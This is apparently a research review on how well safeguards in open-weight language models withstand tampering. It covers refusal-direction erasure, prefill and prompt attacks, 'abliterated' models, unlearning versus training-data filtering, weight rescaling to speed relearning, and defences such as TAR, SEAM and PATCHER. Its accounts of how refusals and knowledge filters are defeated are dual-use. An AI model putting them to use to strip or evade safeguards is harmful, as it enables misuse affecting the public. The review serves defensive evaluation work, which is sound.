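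Much of the work on protecting open-weight models has focused on fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether two such defences withstand attacks that involve no training. One defence, TAR, trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and the other, SEAM, makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. With one exception, the defended models gave harmful answers to fewer than 10% of requests before the attacks. The attacks raised this to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model, the defence and the test.

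Most of the increase in harmful answers came from erasing a refusal direction. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights and the SEAM defence, this raised the rate of harmful answers on three tests from between 0% and 2% to between 73% and 96%. With the TAR defence, the rate rose less on two of the tests, from 5% to 26% and from 4% to 62%. On the third, the TAR model already gave harmful answers to 29% of requests before the attack. The paper reports the rate after the attack as 33% in one place and 77% in another, so it is unclear how well TAR did on that test.

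Supplying a fixed, friendly opening worked much less well, raising the same SEAM model's rates only to between 6% and 10%. Qi and colleagues had got far higher rates by supplying the beginnings of actual harmful answers.

The high rates for erasure overstate how often a single altered model would give harmful answers. Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit and counted an attack as successful if any of them produced a harmful answer. When they used separate requests to choose one version in advance, the SEAM model's rates were 58%, 84% and 8%. With ten versions, the rates were 70%, 96% and 93%. An attacker can easily keep ten versions and try each in turn, but only the single-version rates measure removal as defined above.

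The edit had little effect on the models' general knowledge. On a broad knowledge test, the SEAM model's score fell from 63.0% to 61.5%, while the TAR model's rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. The undefended model had scored 68.0%, so TAR itself had lowered the score far more than the edit did in either model. The edited TAR model did get worse at following everyday instructions.

Kuo and colleagues also tried a remedy that simulates the edit during training and teaches the model not to give harmful answers afterwards. They report that adding it to existing defences reduced the success of these attacks by 10% to 20%. On a small Gemma model, the success rate of erasure fell from 80% to 64% when the remedy was added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when it was added to TAR. On the larger Llama model, the remedy alone did nothing against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR worked better, but erasure still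 succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reached a similar conclusion with three other models. One had safety built into its pretraining, and another had a defence meant to make it self-destruct under harmful fine-tuning. The study combined malicious system prompts with openings supplied for the models' answers, and separately erased refusal from the models' activity. Harmful answers increased substantially. The paper recommends that developers test a model against changes to its prompts, activity and weights before releasing it.

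### How common stripped models are

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of removing the refusals themselves. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. A common label is "abliterated", which means that someone has erased the model's refusal direction.

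The labels don't prove that removal worked. In one uploader's own tests, a stripped version of GLM-5.3 still refused 7.5% of harmful requests. But Stokel-Walker reports that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request when Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested it without its safety restrictions. In separate tests, the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

Removing refusals has also become a business. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and at the end of that month a start-up called Abliteration launched a version without the built-in refusals. 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026) reports that the company said it had edited the model's weights and kept its reasoning and coding abilities. Abliteration markets its models for work that mainstream models often refuse, such as offensive hacking and security testing. Its models still don't produce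 text about child sexual abuse or self-harm, so a seller can remove most refusals and still block chosen subjects.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or generate malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that the uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Other stripped versions stayed up, including some also advertised for hacking, and the company didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removal merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, was more worried about mass distribution.

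## Refusing to use knowledge and not having it

Removing a model's refusals gains an attacker little if the model never learned how to make a biological weapon, because the attacker would still have to teach it. Developers can try to keep a model from having this knowledge by filtering the training data or by training the finished model to lose it (unlearning), but it is hard to tell whether they have succeeded.

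A capability is absent if the weights don't contain it. It is suppressed if the weights still contain it but later training keeps it out of the model's answers. On a multiple-choice test such as WMDP-Bio, a model with suppressed knowledge and a model with none can both score little better than chance.

### How to tell suppression from absence

Researchers retrain the model on the dangerous subject and count the steps until its score recovers. They then train a model that never had the capability and count the steps it takes to reach the same score. The first model should get there much faster if its knowledge was only suppressed, and should take about as long as the second if the knowledge was absent.

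If the training text contains the answers, a model that recovers them quickly may only have learned them from that text. Text on unrelated subjects avoids this problem because it can bring back old knowledge but can't teach the missing facts.

In one test in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave models further training on general encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology. Some of the models had a safeguard called Circuit Breaking, which developers add after pretraining and which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes dangerous text. These models soon did better on dangerous biology again, so the knowledge must still have been in their weights. Other models had seen very little dangerous text because the researchers had filtered it out of the training data, and their scores did not change.

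### Why unlearning mostly suppresses

In the February 2026 paper that introduced their defence against retraining, Rosati and colleagues also tested nine earlier unlearning methods and related defences. Other researchers had applied each one to a Llama model with 8 billion weights, and the resulting models scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP-Bio. Rosati and colleagues trained these models on 1,020 of the test's questions and checked them on 255 others. With the largest training steps they used, all nine models passed 60% within 20 to 66 steps on average. A Llama model without unlearning started at 48% and took 10 steps to pass 60%.

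With the smallest steps, seven of the nine models were still below 60% after 510 steps. A developer who tested only with small steps would have concluded that these seven methods worked.

The comparison lacks a Llama model that never learned the biology, which someone would have to train from scratch. Practice on test questions also teaches a model how to take the test, so some of the rise in score may not be recovered knowledge. The encyclopedia result doesn't have this weakness, but it covers only Circuit Breaking and a variant of it. Together the two experiments are good evidence that the usual methods suppress knowledge, though they don't prove it for each method.

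Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, trace the problem to the objective used in unlearning training. This training makes dangerous answers less probable and tries to leave other answers unchanged. Both aims concern the model's current answers, so they don't limit how the weights would change if someone trained the model on new dangerous text.

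How much a model improves from a training step depends on how sensitive its answers are to small changes in its weights. Unlearning can lower a model's score without reducing this sensitivity. Li and colleagues construct two models that give identical answers, but one improves far more than the other from the same training step.

The researchers also tested a small Qwen model that had never seen any facts about 20 authors. They applied four unlearning methods, using a few facts about each author, and then trained the model on other facts about the same people. A measure of how readily the model reproduced the right answers rose from 0.112 to 0.326 after one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 after another. The experiment shows that unlearning leaves a model able to learn the forbidden subject afresh. This weakness is separate from suppression, which the experiment doesn't test because the model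 had no knowledge of these authors to suppress.

### Leaving the material out of the training data

If later training only hides knowledge, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this with weapons-related biology.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. The first searched each document for 6,178 terms, which a language model had picked out of biology papers close to the subjects of WMDP-Bio. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. The rest went to the second stage, a small language model that the researchers had trained to recognise dangerous biology from the text as a whole. Because the word search dealt with most of the documents, the second stage needed only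 0.83% as much computation as training the main model.

In tests, the word search flagged 98% of the dangerous documents, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The second stage is meant to put the harmless ones back.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they used only the word search and removed everything it caught, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training. For the "weak filter" model, they used the word search for the main part and both stages for the last 50 billion tokens. Other researchers later attacked the strongly filtered model, whose training data had not gone through the second stage.

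Many WMDP-Bio questions can be guessed from the answer choices alone. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% without seeing the questions. To find out what their own models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868. On these the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. In a harder version of the test, where a model has to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance.

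The filtered models might have done badly because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and the weakly filtered model further on harmless ones. Both improved by about two percentage points, so the gap stayed about the same. Filtering had little effect on other test scores. The weakly filtered model scored 44.7% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model, and did slightly better than the unfiltered model on three tests of common sense and reading.

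Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on scientific papers for 10,000 steps, a total of 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout and were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pretraining. They also tried to strengthen the effect of filtering by adding deliberately false biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the scores.

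They did not consider 10,000 steps a large number, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They thought good training text might be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The models were also small, weaker than others of their size, and not trained as chatbots. Even so, the UK AI Security Institute names careful choice of training data as one of the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. The other is testing by people with full access to the model.

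### When the attacker supplies the information

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Circuit Breaking helped here, because a model with scrambled activity can't make much use of the abstract either. A model with both filtering and Circuit Breaking also resisted a wider range of attacks than a model with only one. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, all the defences failed.

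How much this matters depends on what the model adds. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. That is a fair point about the small models they tested, which could do little more than pick an answer out of an abstract, but it is less reassuring for a model that can search the literature by itself and explain to a beginner how the results of several papers fit together.

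The same property is useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data and give trusted customers, such as vaccine researchers, access to a separate database that the model can read.

### The same answers, a different speed of learning

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the idea that slow learning shows a lack of knowledge, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that how fast a model learns also depends on how the weights represent it, and that an attacker can change that representation without changing any of the model's answers.

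A toy model with two weights, a and b, multiplies its input by both, so its answer to the input 1 is a × b. That answer is 1 if a and b are both 1, and also if a is 10 and b is 0.1. These two versions of the model agree on every other input as well.

Suppose someone trains both versions on an example where the right answer to the input 1 is 2, so the error is 1. In gradient descent, the simplest kind of training, each weight changes by the step size times the error times the other weight. Take a step size of 0.001. In the first version, both weights rise to 1.001, and the answer rises from 1 to about 1.002. In the second version, weight a hardly changes, but weight b rises by 0.01 to 0.11, and the answer rises from 1 to about 1.1, which is about 50 times the change in the first version.

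For small steps, the general rule is:

change in answer ≈ step size × error × (a² + b²)

The sum in brackets is 2 for the first version and about 100 for the second, so learning is faster with the second. Switching between the versions, in either direction, doesn't change the knowledge in the model.

Many weights in a large language model affect its answers only through a product of this kind. Rescaling them takes one pass through the weights and requires no training or data.

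Rescaling has a limit. With a step size of 0.1, the second version would overshoot the right answer and land at about 11, while the first would move to a reasonable 1.21. Rescaling therefore works much like taking larger steps, and it helps an attacker only if the original steps were smaller than the model could tolerate. Rosati and colleagues show in one experiment with a small part of a model that rescaling and taking larger steps are exactly equivalent.

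They also construct a case in which a model has no relevant information and still learns at once. The input x is either 1 or −1, the right answer is x itself, and the model answers a × x with a set to 0. Its answer is always 0, which reveals nothing. A single training step of size 1 changes a to 1, and every answer is then right, because the input already contained what the model needed. A filtered language model might be in a similar position if the ordinary biology it has learned brings it close to knowing the dangerous kind.

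These examples prove the general claim in the paper's title. A developer can't guarantee that a model will learn slowly just by showing that it lacks the information. The examples don't show how fast any real filtered model can learn, which has to be measured by experiment.

### What happened when the filtered model was rescaled

Rosati and colleagues took the unfiltered and strongly filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues had published and trained them on 1,173 questions from WMDP-Bio, keeping 100 others for testing. Each run went through the training questions once, in 293 training steps, and they repeated it three times with the questions in a different order. They trained both models as published, a version of the filtered model rescaled to learn faster, and a version of the unfiltered model rescaled to learn more slowly.

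| Model | Final score on the training questions | Final score on the 100 other questions | Median updates to first reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as published | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, slowed down | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered, as published | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, sped up | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The filtered model, as published, learned less than the unfiltered one. A sped-up version of it scored 69.3% on the training questions, slightly above the unfiltered model's 68.9%. A slowed-down version of the unfiltered model took longer to reach 60% than either filtered version, although it had been trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues infer from these results that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance.

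That inference goes beyond what the experiment shows. By the paper's own argument, a fair comparison has to use the scaling at which each model learns fastest, since an attacker can choose the scaling. The experiment rescaled the filtered model to speed up its learning but did not rescale the unfiltered one. If the unfiltered model also learned faster after rescaling, the gap could open again. The experiment also tried only one faster setting for the filtered model, so that model's top learning speed is unknown.

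The 100 test questions are a better guide to what the models learned, because a model can memorise answers to the questions it trains on. On these questions, speeding up the filtered model cut its deficit from 14.7 points to six. With only 100 questions and three runs, the remaining gap could be chance, so the experiment doesn't settle whether any advantage from filtering remains.

The filtered model also may not have learned any biology. Rosati and colleagues used the full set of WMDP-Bio questions, including those that O'Brien and colleagues had removed because models could guess the answers. The sped-up filtered model scored 54.0%, no better than the best score other language models got without seeing the questions. Training on over a thousand questions from the same test could easily teach a model to guess in this way. The unfiltered model may have learned to guess too, but it ended at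 60.0%.

The slowed-down model is good evidence for the narrower point that a model can know a subject and still relearn it slowly, so slow relearning alone doesn't prove ignorance. But this doesn't explain why the filtered model was slow, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models with the same design and procedure and did not deliberately rescale either.

It is also unclear whether the result carries over to other training methods. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent and note that other methods need their own analysis. Many people fine-tune language models with adaptive methods, which compensate for some differences in scale by choosing a separate step size for each weight. If such a method moved both weights of the toy model by the same amount, the rescaled version would learn about five times as fast as the original, compared with 50 times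 under gradient descent, so rescaling might still help, but probably less.

The experiment also does not cover long attacks. It stopped after 293 updates on short questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on scientific papers. A head start of a few dozen updates may not matter over thousands of steps, or rescaling may keep helping throughout. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion about the two models to "these runs and budget". Nobody has repeated the long attack after rescaling both models so that each learns as fast as possible.

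### A weakness in the retraining test

Rescaling also complicates the standard test for whether knowledge is suppressed or absent. Rosati and colleagues trained a very small language model to sort news stories by subject, then used unlearning to make it forget two of the subjects. The model needed about 252 steps to recover, while a comparison model that had never learned to sort news needed only about 75. By this measure, the unlearned model had less knowledge of the task than a model that had never learned it.

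They then rescaled one copy of the unlearned model. This left its answers unchanged but cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. Judged by recovery time, the copy had looked more ignorant than the comparison model before rescaling, and afterwards it looked as if the knowledge had been there all along. This was a single run, and again they didn't rescale the comparison model. The two models were also not a close match, because the comparison model was much worse at the subjects the unlearned model was supposed to remember.

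A fair test would therefore try several scalings and step sizes on both models and compare the fastest recovery for each. Fast recovery is then good evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, while slow recovery is weaker evidence that it was absent, because an untried method might be faster.

Suppression can also be a matter of degree. In another experiment, Rosati and colleagues gave a small language model the same amount of practice on a task at different points during a long run of unrelated training. The model generally took longer to relearn the task when the practice had come early, with a lot of other training after it, even though nobody had tried to make it forget.

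### Why another test took only 126 steps

Rosati and colleagues also tested the strongly filtered model in their February paper. The model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 training steps, although O'Brien and colleagues had reported resistance for up to 10,000 steps. The results are compatible because the tests used different training material and defined success differently.

O'Brien and colleagues trained the model on scientific papers, so it had to extract facts from long technical texts and then apply them to questions in another form. Rosati and colleagues trained it on questions from WMDP-Bio itself, with the right answers, as they had done with the unlearned models. This shows the model both the kind of fact it will need and the form in which it has to answer. At 126 steps, it had not yet gone through all the questions once.

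O'Brien and colleagues judged success mainly by questions whose answers are hard to guess, and checked whether the filtered models caught up with the unfiltered one. Rosati and colleagues used the full test and stopped as soon as the score passed 60%. The unfiltered model scores 52.8% on the full test before any fine-tuning. The filtered model therefore finished above the unfiltered model's original score, which suggests that it had learned both some biology and how to do well on the test.

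The size of the training steps mattered too. When Rosati and colleagues used smaller steps, the filtered model reached only 47.6% after 510 steps.

The 126 steps are still roughly two to six times the 20 to 66 that the nine models with unlearning or related defences needed in the same test, but O'Brien and colleagues reported a tenfold advantage. Even this smaller advantage may not come from filtering. The nine models were versions of Llama, which was better at biology from the start, and the February test did not include the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*. In the October experiment, that unfiltered model took 125 updates to reach 60% on its training questions, so the *Deep Ignorance* models may be slow largely because they are weaker in general.

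Both results are useful to a developer. A filtered model can quickly learn to pass a quiz if someone gives it hundreds of questions with answers. But a quiz score of 60% doesn't mean the model can guide someone through making a weapon. An attacker who wanted that would need training material that covers the whole process. The long test with scientific papers is closer to this situation, though its papers were also a harmless substitute.

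### Which dangers filtering suits

Filtering works best when the danger depends on specific facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why it worked for biology. A model can't easily work out from general knowledge which mutations researchers observed in a particular virus, and a developer can leave out the papers that report them without making the model worse at most other things.

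Hacking is different because much of it is ordinary programming skill. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code closely and notice where the code does something its author didn't intend, which is also how a programmer finds other bugs. A developer who removed everything that teaches this from the training data would end up with a model that can't program.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a limited form of withholding knowledge in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it says rivals leading American models at coding (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting security flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. The company traced the improvement to security material in the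 general training data and to security tasks in a later stage that rewards the model for solving problems. It removed both from the public version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

It then compared the public version with one trained on everything. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. Given the source code and a short hint, the model had to find a way to run code of its choice on the target. Within three attempts, the version trained on everything succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks. The public version failed twice as often but still succeeded on 81.0%. Maier notes that the public version is much better at this than its predecessor, Kimi K3.

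Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight model to push the limits of AI hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier mentions no test of whether retraining would restore the lost ability in an account of the announcement. The 9.5-point drop therefore shows how filtering affected the model as released, but the model's resistance to tampering is unknown.

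There are reasons to expect little resistance. K3.1 Pro has the same base as Kimi K3, and Moonshot removed material only from later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro probably kept whatever the base had learned about security. It also kept the programming skill that hacking builds on. An attacker would have to supply security tasks like those Moonshot removed, but descriptions of known flaws are widely available because programmers need them to fix their software.

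Filtering is also a poor way to make a model refuse to do harm. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data and then trained the models to refuse. Certain jailbreaks worked better on some of these models than on models trained on the harmful text. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models from one of the studies, the filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones.

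They hypothesise that this is because insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no precise knowledge. A model can write an abusive message with words it learned from harmless text. It may even need some familiarity with harmful behaviour to recognise it and refuse.

A developer who filters dangerous biology out of a model's training data still needs refusal training for fraud, harassment and most other misuse. Biology also still needs a safeguard, because a user can paste a dangerous paper into the prompt. The filtered model can understand the paper, and only a refusal or a safeguard like Circuit Breaking can stop it from helping.

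## Training a model to resist later changes

A few steps of fine-tuning can undo ordinary refusal training. A developer who expects attackers to retrain the model can search in advance for weights that make it refuse harmful requests and make it hard to retrain to answer them. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the aim is to make the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of full retraining than to that of a few fine-tuning steps.

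### Self-destructing models

The idea comes from Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*. Despite the name, their model doesn't break when someone attacks it. It should stay useful for its intended tasks but give an attacker no head start on a harmful one, so that the attacker might as well train a new model from scratch. They defined the head start as a difference:

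head start = best harmful-task score from the released model − best score from an untrained model

The attacker has the same examples and can try the same range of training methods for both models. The goal is a head start of zero or less. Henderson and colleagues defined a similar measure for computing power but left testing it to later work.

One method simulates the attack during training. It trains a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps, then changes the original weights so that the same training would have worked less well. It also keeps training the model on a task it should still do well, since otherwise the model would become bad at harmless tasks too.

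The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of short biographies. The desired task was identifying a person's profession. The harmful task was identifying their gender, which stood in for a government using a model to pick out members of a minority. The simulated attacker could try 50 combinations of training settings. The protected model learned to identify gender no better than an untrained model did, and it remained good at identifying professions. An older method, which removes information about gender without rehearsing any retraining, had no effect. Rehearsing 16 steps of retraining was enough, although the attacks in the test ran for up to 1,000 steps.

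The experiment used a task with two possible answers and a model far smaller than any chatbot. Henderson and colleagues warned against over-confidence and expected attackers to find ways around some of the techniques. They also noted that a developer has to decide in advance which tasks are harmful and collect examples of them, which carries its own risks.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack on a chatbot

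Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to a Llama 3 chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on dangerous material for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
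2. Measure how much of the safeguard survives in the copy.
3. Work out which small changes to the weights would restore the safeguard in the copy, and apply them to the original.
4. In the same update, correct the original so that it still handles harmless text as before.

For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds of this procedure, using different kinds of training text in the attacks. The third step is a shortcut, because an exact calculation would trace how each change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of the attack, which would take far more computing power.

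The whole procedure searches for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

a × (safeguard's failure after a simulated attack) + b × (loss of ability before any attack)

The program averages the first term over many simulated attacks. The numbers a and b set the weight of each aim. If a were zero, this would be ordinary training, and if b were zero, the program could satisfy the formula by ruining the model.

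The results depended heavily on how the program measured failure. Henderson and colleagues had made the attacker's errors as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on the larger model, the errors rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack, but by the later steps the attack was succeeding again. When they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next token of a dangerous text, the simulated attacks failed throughout. For refusals, they used a different measure, which compares the probability of a refusal with that of a harmful answer.

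"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" claimed that attackers could not remove its safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". The evidence came from 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long and some 5,000. The TAR model scored 24.0% on WMDP-Bio before the attacks and an average of 31.3% afterwards, where guessing gives 25%. Models trained with four other unlearning methods averaged between 57% and 60% after the same attacks.

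TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model, compared with 72.5% with the ordinary Llama model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that the knowledge safeguard failed against two of the 28 attacks, a problem they expected later work to fix easily. Both attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of weights instead of all of them.

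### Scrambling the model's internal activity

More than two years before the work on rescaling, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove what an attacker would build on. Their method doesn't simulate an attack. It trains the model on three aims at once:

error on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful activity from noise) − β × (error on harmful answers)

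Training minimizes this total. The first term preserves the model's ordinary abilities. The middle term pushes the model's internal activity at every layer towards random noise when it processes harmful text. The last term is subtracted, so minimizing the total makes harmful answers less probable. The numbers α and β set the balance between the terms.

The noise term provided most of the protection. The strongest attack in the main comparison trained a small Llama 2 chat model on 10,000 harmful examples, which raised the undefended model's harmfulness score from 0.05 to 0.73. After the same attack, the score was 0.77 with only the other two terms as a defence and 0.12 with all three. Rosati and colleagues found that training without the noise term mainly changed the last layers, so the attacker could still use the earlier ones. When they applied the full method but kept the earliest layers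 fixed, the protection disappeared.

The defended model could still learn harmless tasks, such as turning tables of data into sentences, about as well as the original. It also resisted training on five kinds of harm that Rosati and colleagues had left out of the defence, scoring 0.14 or less.

However, those attack examples came from the same collection as the ones used to build the defence, and an attacker is unlikely to use that collection. Rosati and colleagues reported that harmful questions from a different collection could break the defence, as could larger training steps and more data. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a model with this defence gave harmful answers in 74.5% of attempts after fine-tuning, about as often as an ordinary chat model.

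### Making harmful training ruin the model

A developer can try to make a retrained model useless to an attacker instead of trying to prevent the retraining. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method designed so that training a model on harmful answers damages its general abilities.

SEAM works on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which shows how the model's error would change if that weight increased. Training lowers the error by moving the weights against the gradient. A model has one gradient for harmful answers and another for ordinary answers, and for a small step of harmful training:

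rise in ordinary error ≈ −(step size) × (harmful gradient · ordinary gradient)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients entry by entry and adding the results. If both gradients point roughly the same way, the sum is positive, so training towards harmful answers also makes ordinary answers a little better. SEAM trains the model until the gradients point in opposite directions. The sum is then negative, and each step towards harmful answers makes ordinary answers worse.

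A short attack might succeed before it does much damage to the model. SEAM therefore also makes harmful answers much less probable at the start, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests as well. Wang and colleagues say this leaves attackers in a "no-win situation", because a mild attack leaves the refusals intact and a strong one makes the model useless.

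An attacker can get around this defense in several ways. The ruined model is only a copy, so the attacker loses one training run and can try something else. Mixing ordinary examples into the harmful ones might repair the damage as it happens. The defense also works only against someone who trains the model. Erasing a refusal direction takes no training, which may be why it worked so well against SEAM when Kuo and colleagues tried it.

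### Four templates

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against harmful fine-tuning, twelve of them from 2025 or later, and sorts them into two strategies. Twelve of the fifteen use "anchoring", which is meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, including SEAM, use "self-destruction", which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is designed to destroy the model's abilities in the process. Henderson and colleagues' method counts as anchoring, despite its name.

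Zloczower and colleagues also found that the training objectives follow four templates. Each template adds to ordinary safety training and depends on an assumption about the attack.

| Template | What the training adds | What it assumes about the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Refusals must survive small disturbances to the weights or internal activity | It stays close to the released model | Vaccine |
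| Information removal | Activity on harmful text must lose its structure | It builds on the representations present at release | Representation noising |
| Look-ahead | The model must pass a test after a simulated attack | It resembles the simulated one | TAR |
| Coupling trap | Harmful progress must damage ordinary abilities | The link holds while the weights change | SEAM |

Defences can simulate an attack during training for two purposes. TAR does this to keep a safeguard intact after the attack. Another defence, CTRAP, simulates one step of harmful training, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with only a fixed error token.

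Developers can build these protections into the weights, but nothing enforces them after release. Zloczower and colleagues argue that continued training will eventually move a model outside the region its defence covers, or exceed the length of attack the defence can withstand. They don't prove this for every method, and the mechanism they sketch is only one possibility. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also suggests that defences of this kind may share limits against adaptive attacks.

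### What happened when the attack continued

Zloczower and colleagues tested their prediction by applying six of the fifteen defences to four open-weight chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Vaccine, VAA and an adapted unlearning method follow the robust-basin template. CTRAP and Booster look ahead by one step. The sixth, SDD, is a coupling trap that trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text on an unrelated subject.

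The researchers fine-tuned every defended and undefended model on 9,000 harmful examples, making three passes through the set. They repeated each attack at three learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, so six defences on four models gave 72 defended runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured the average StrongREJECT score on 1,000 harmful requests and the model's ability on 600 general questions.

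All 72 defended models were more harmful after further training than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, with increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. A rise of 0.022 hardly matters, so the comparison with the undefended models is more informative. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference, as the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528. The defences often didn't delay the increase much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the examples, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

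The attacker often got a useful model as well. With Vaccine on Llama 2, harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at the highest learning rate, while the score on the general questions rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. With CTRAP on Zephyr, another open-weight model, harmfulness ended at 0.521 and the general score fell from 57.4% to 50.1%. VAA on the Qwen model came closer to what a defender wants, because it left the attacker with a poor model. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and fell back to 0.241, and the general score dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

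VAA on Zephyr was the one clear exception, and its harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the model scored only 42.5% on the general questions before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended Zephyr, and fell to 37.8% after the attack at the highest learning rate. Few people would choose to use a model that had lost so much. Part of its resistance may also come from being worse at answering any question.

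The study has several limits. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with one collection of harmful examples and one training objective, and all the attacks used parameter-efficient fine-tuning. They had also used the general questions to choose the settings for four of the defences. They did not test TAR, SEAM or any defence that follows the information-removal template, though other researchers had already overturned some of the original conclusions about TAR and representation noising by changing details of the attack. VAA on Zephyr might also fail if someone trained for longer than three passes.

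On the other hand, the attack was simple, and a skilled attacker would probably do better. Zloczower and colleagues did not tailor it to any defence or add ordinary examples to protect the model's abilities.

### A longer rehearsal

If a defence fails because the attacks simulated in training are too short, a developer can simulate longer ones. This takes a lot of compute with a method like TAR, which simulates new attacks for every update of the weights to be released. PATCHER, a defence from June 2026, reuses each simulated attack many times.

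*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, a method for training a model to keep refusing harmful requests after someone finetunes it to comply. PATCHER first trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and subtracts the original weights from the result. The difference, called an attack vector, is the change the attack made to each weight. For the next 1,000 steps, PATCHER trains the model to refuse harmful requests both as it is and with the attack vector added to its weights. It runs this cycle 15 times, each time simulating a new attack on the latest version of the model. The procedure took a little over twice as long as ordinary refusal training.

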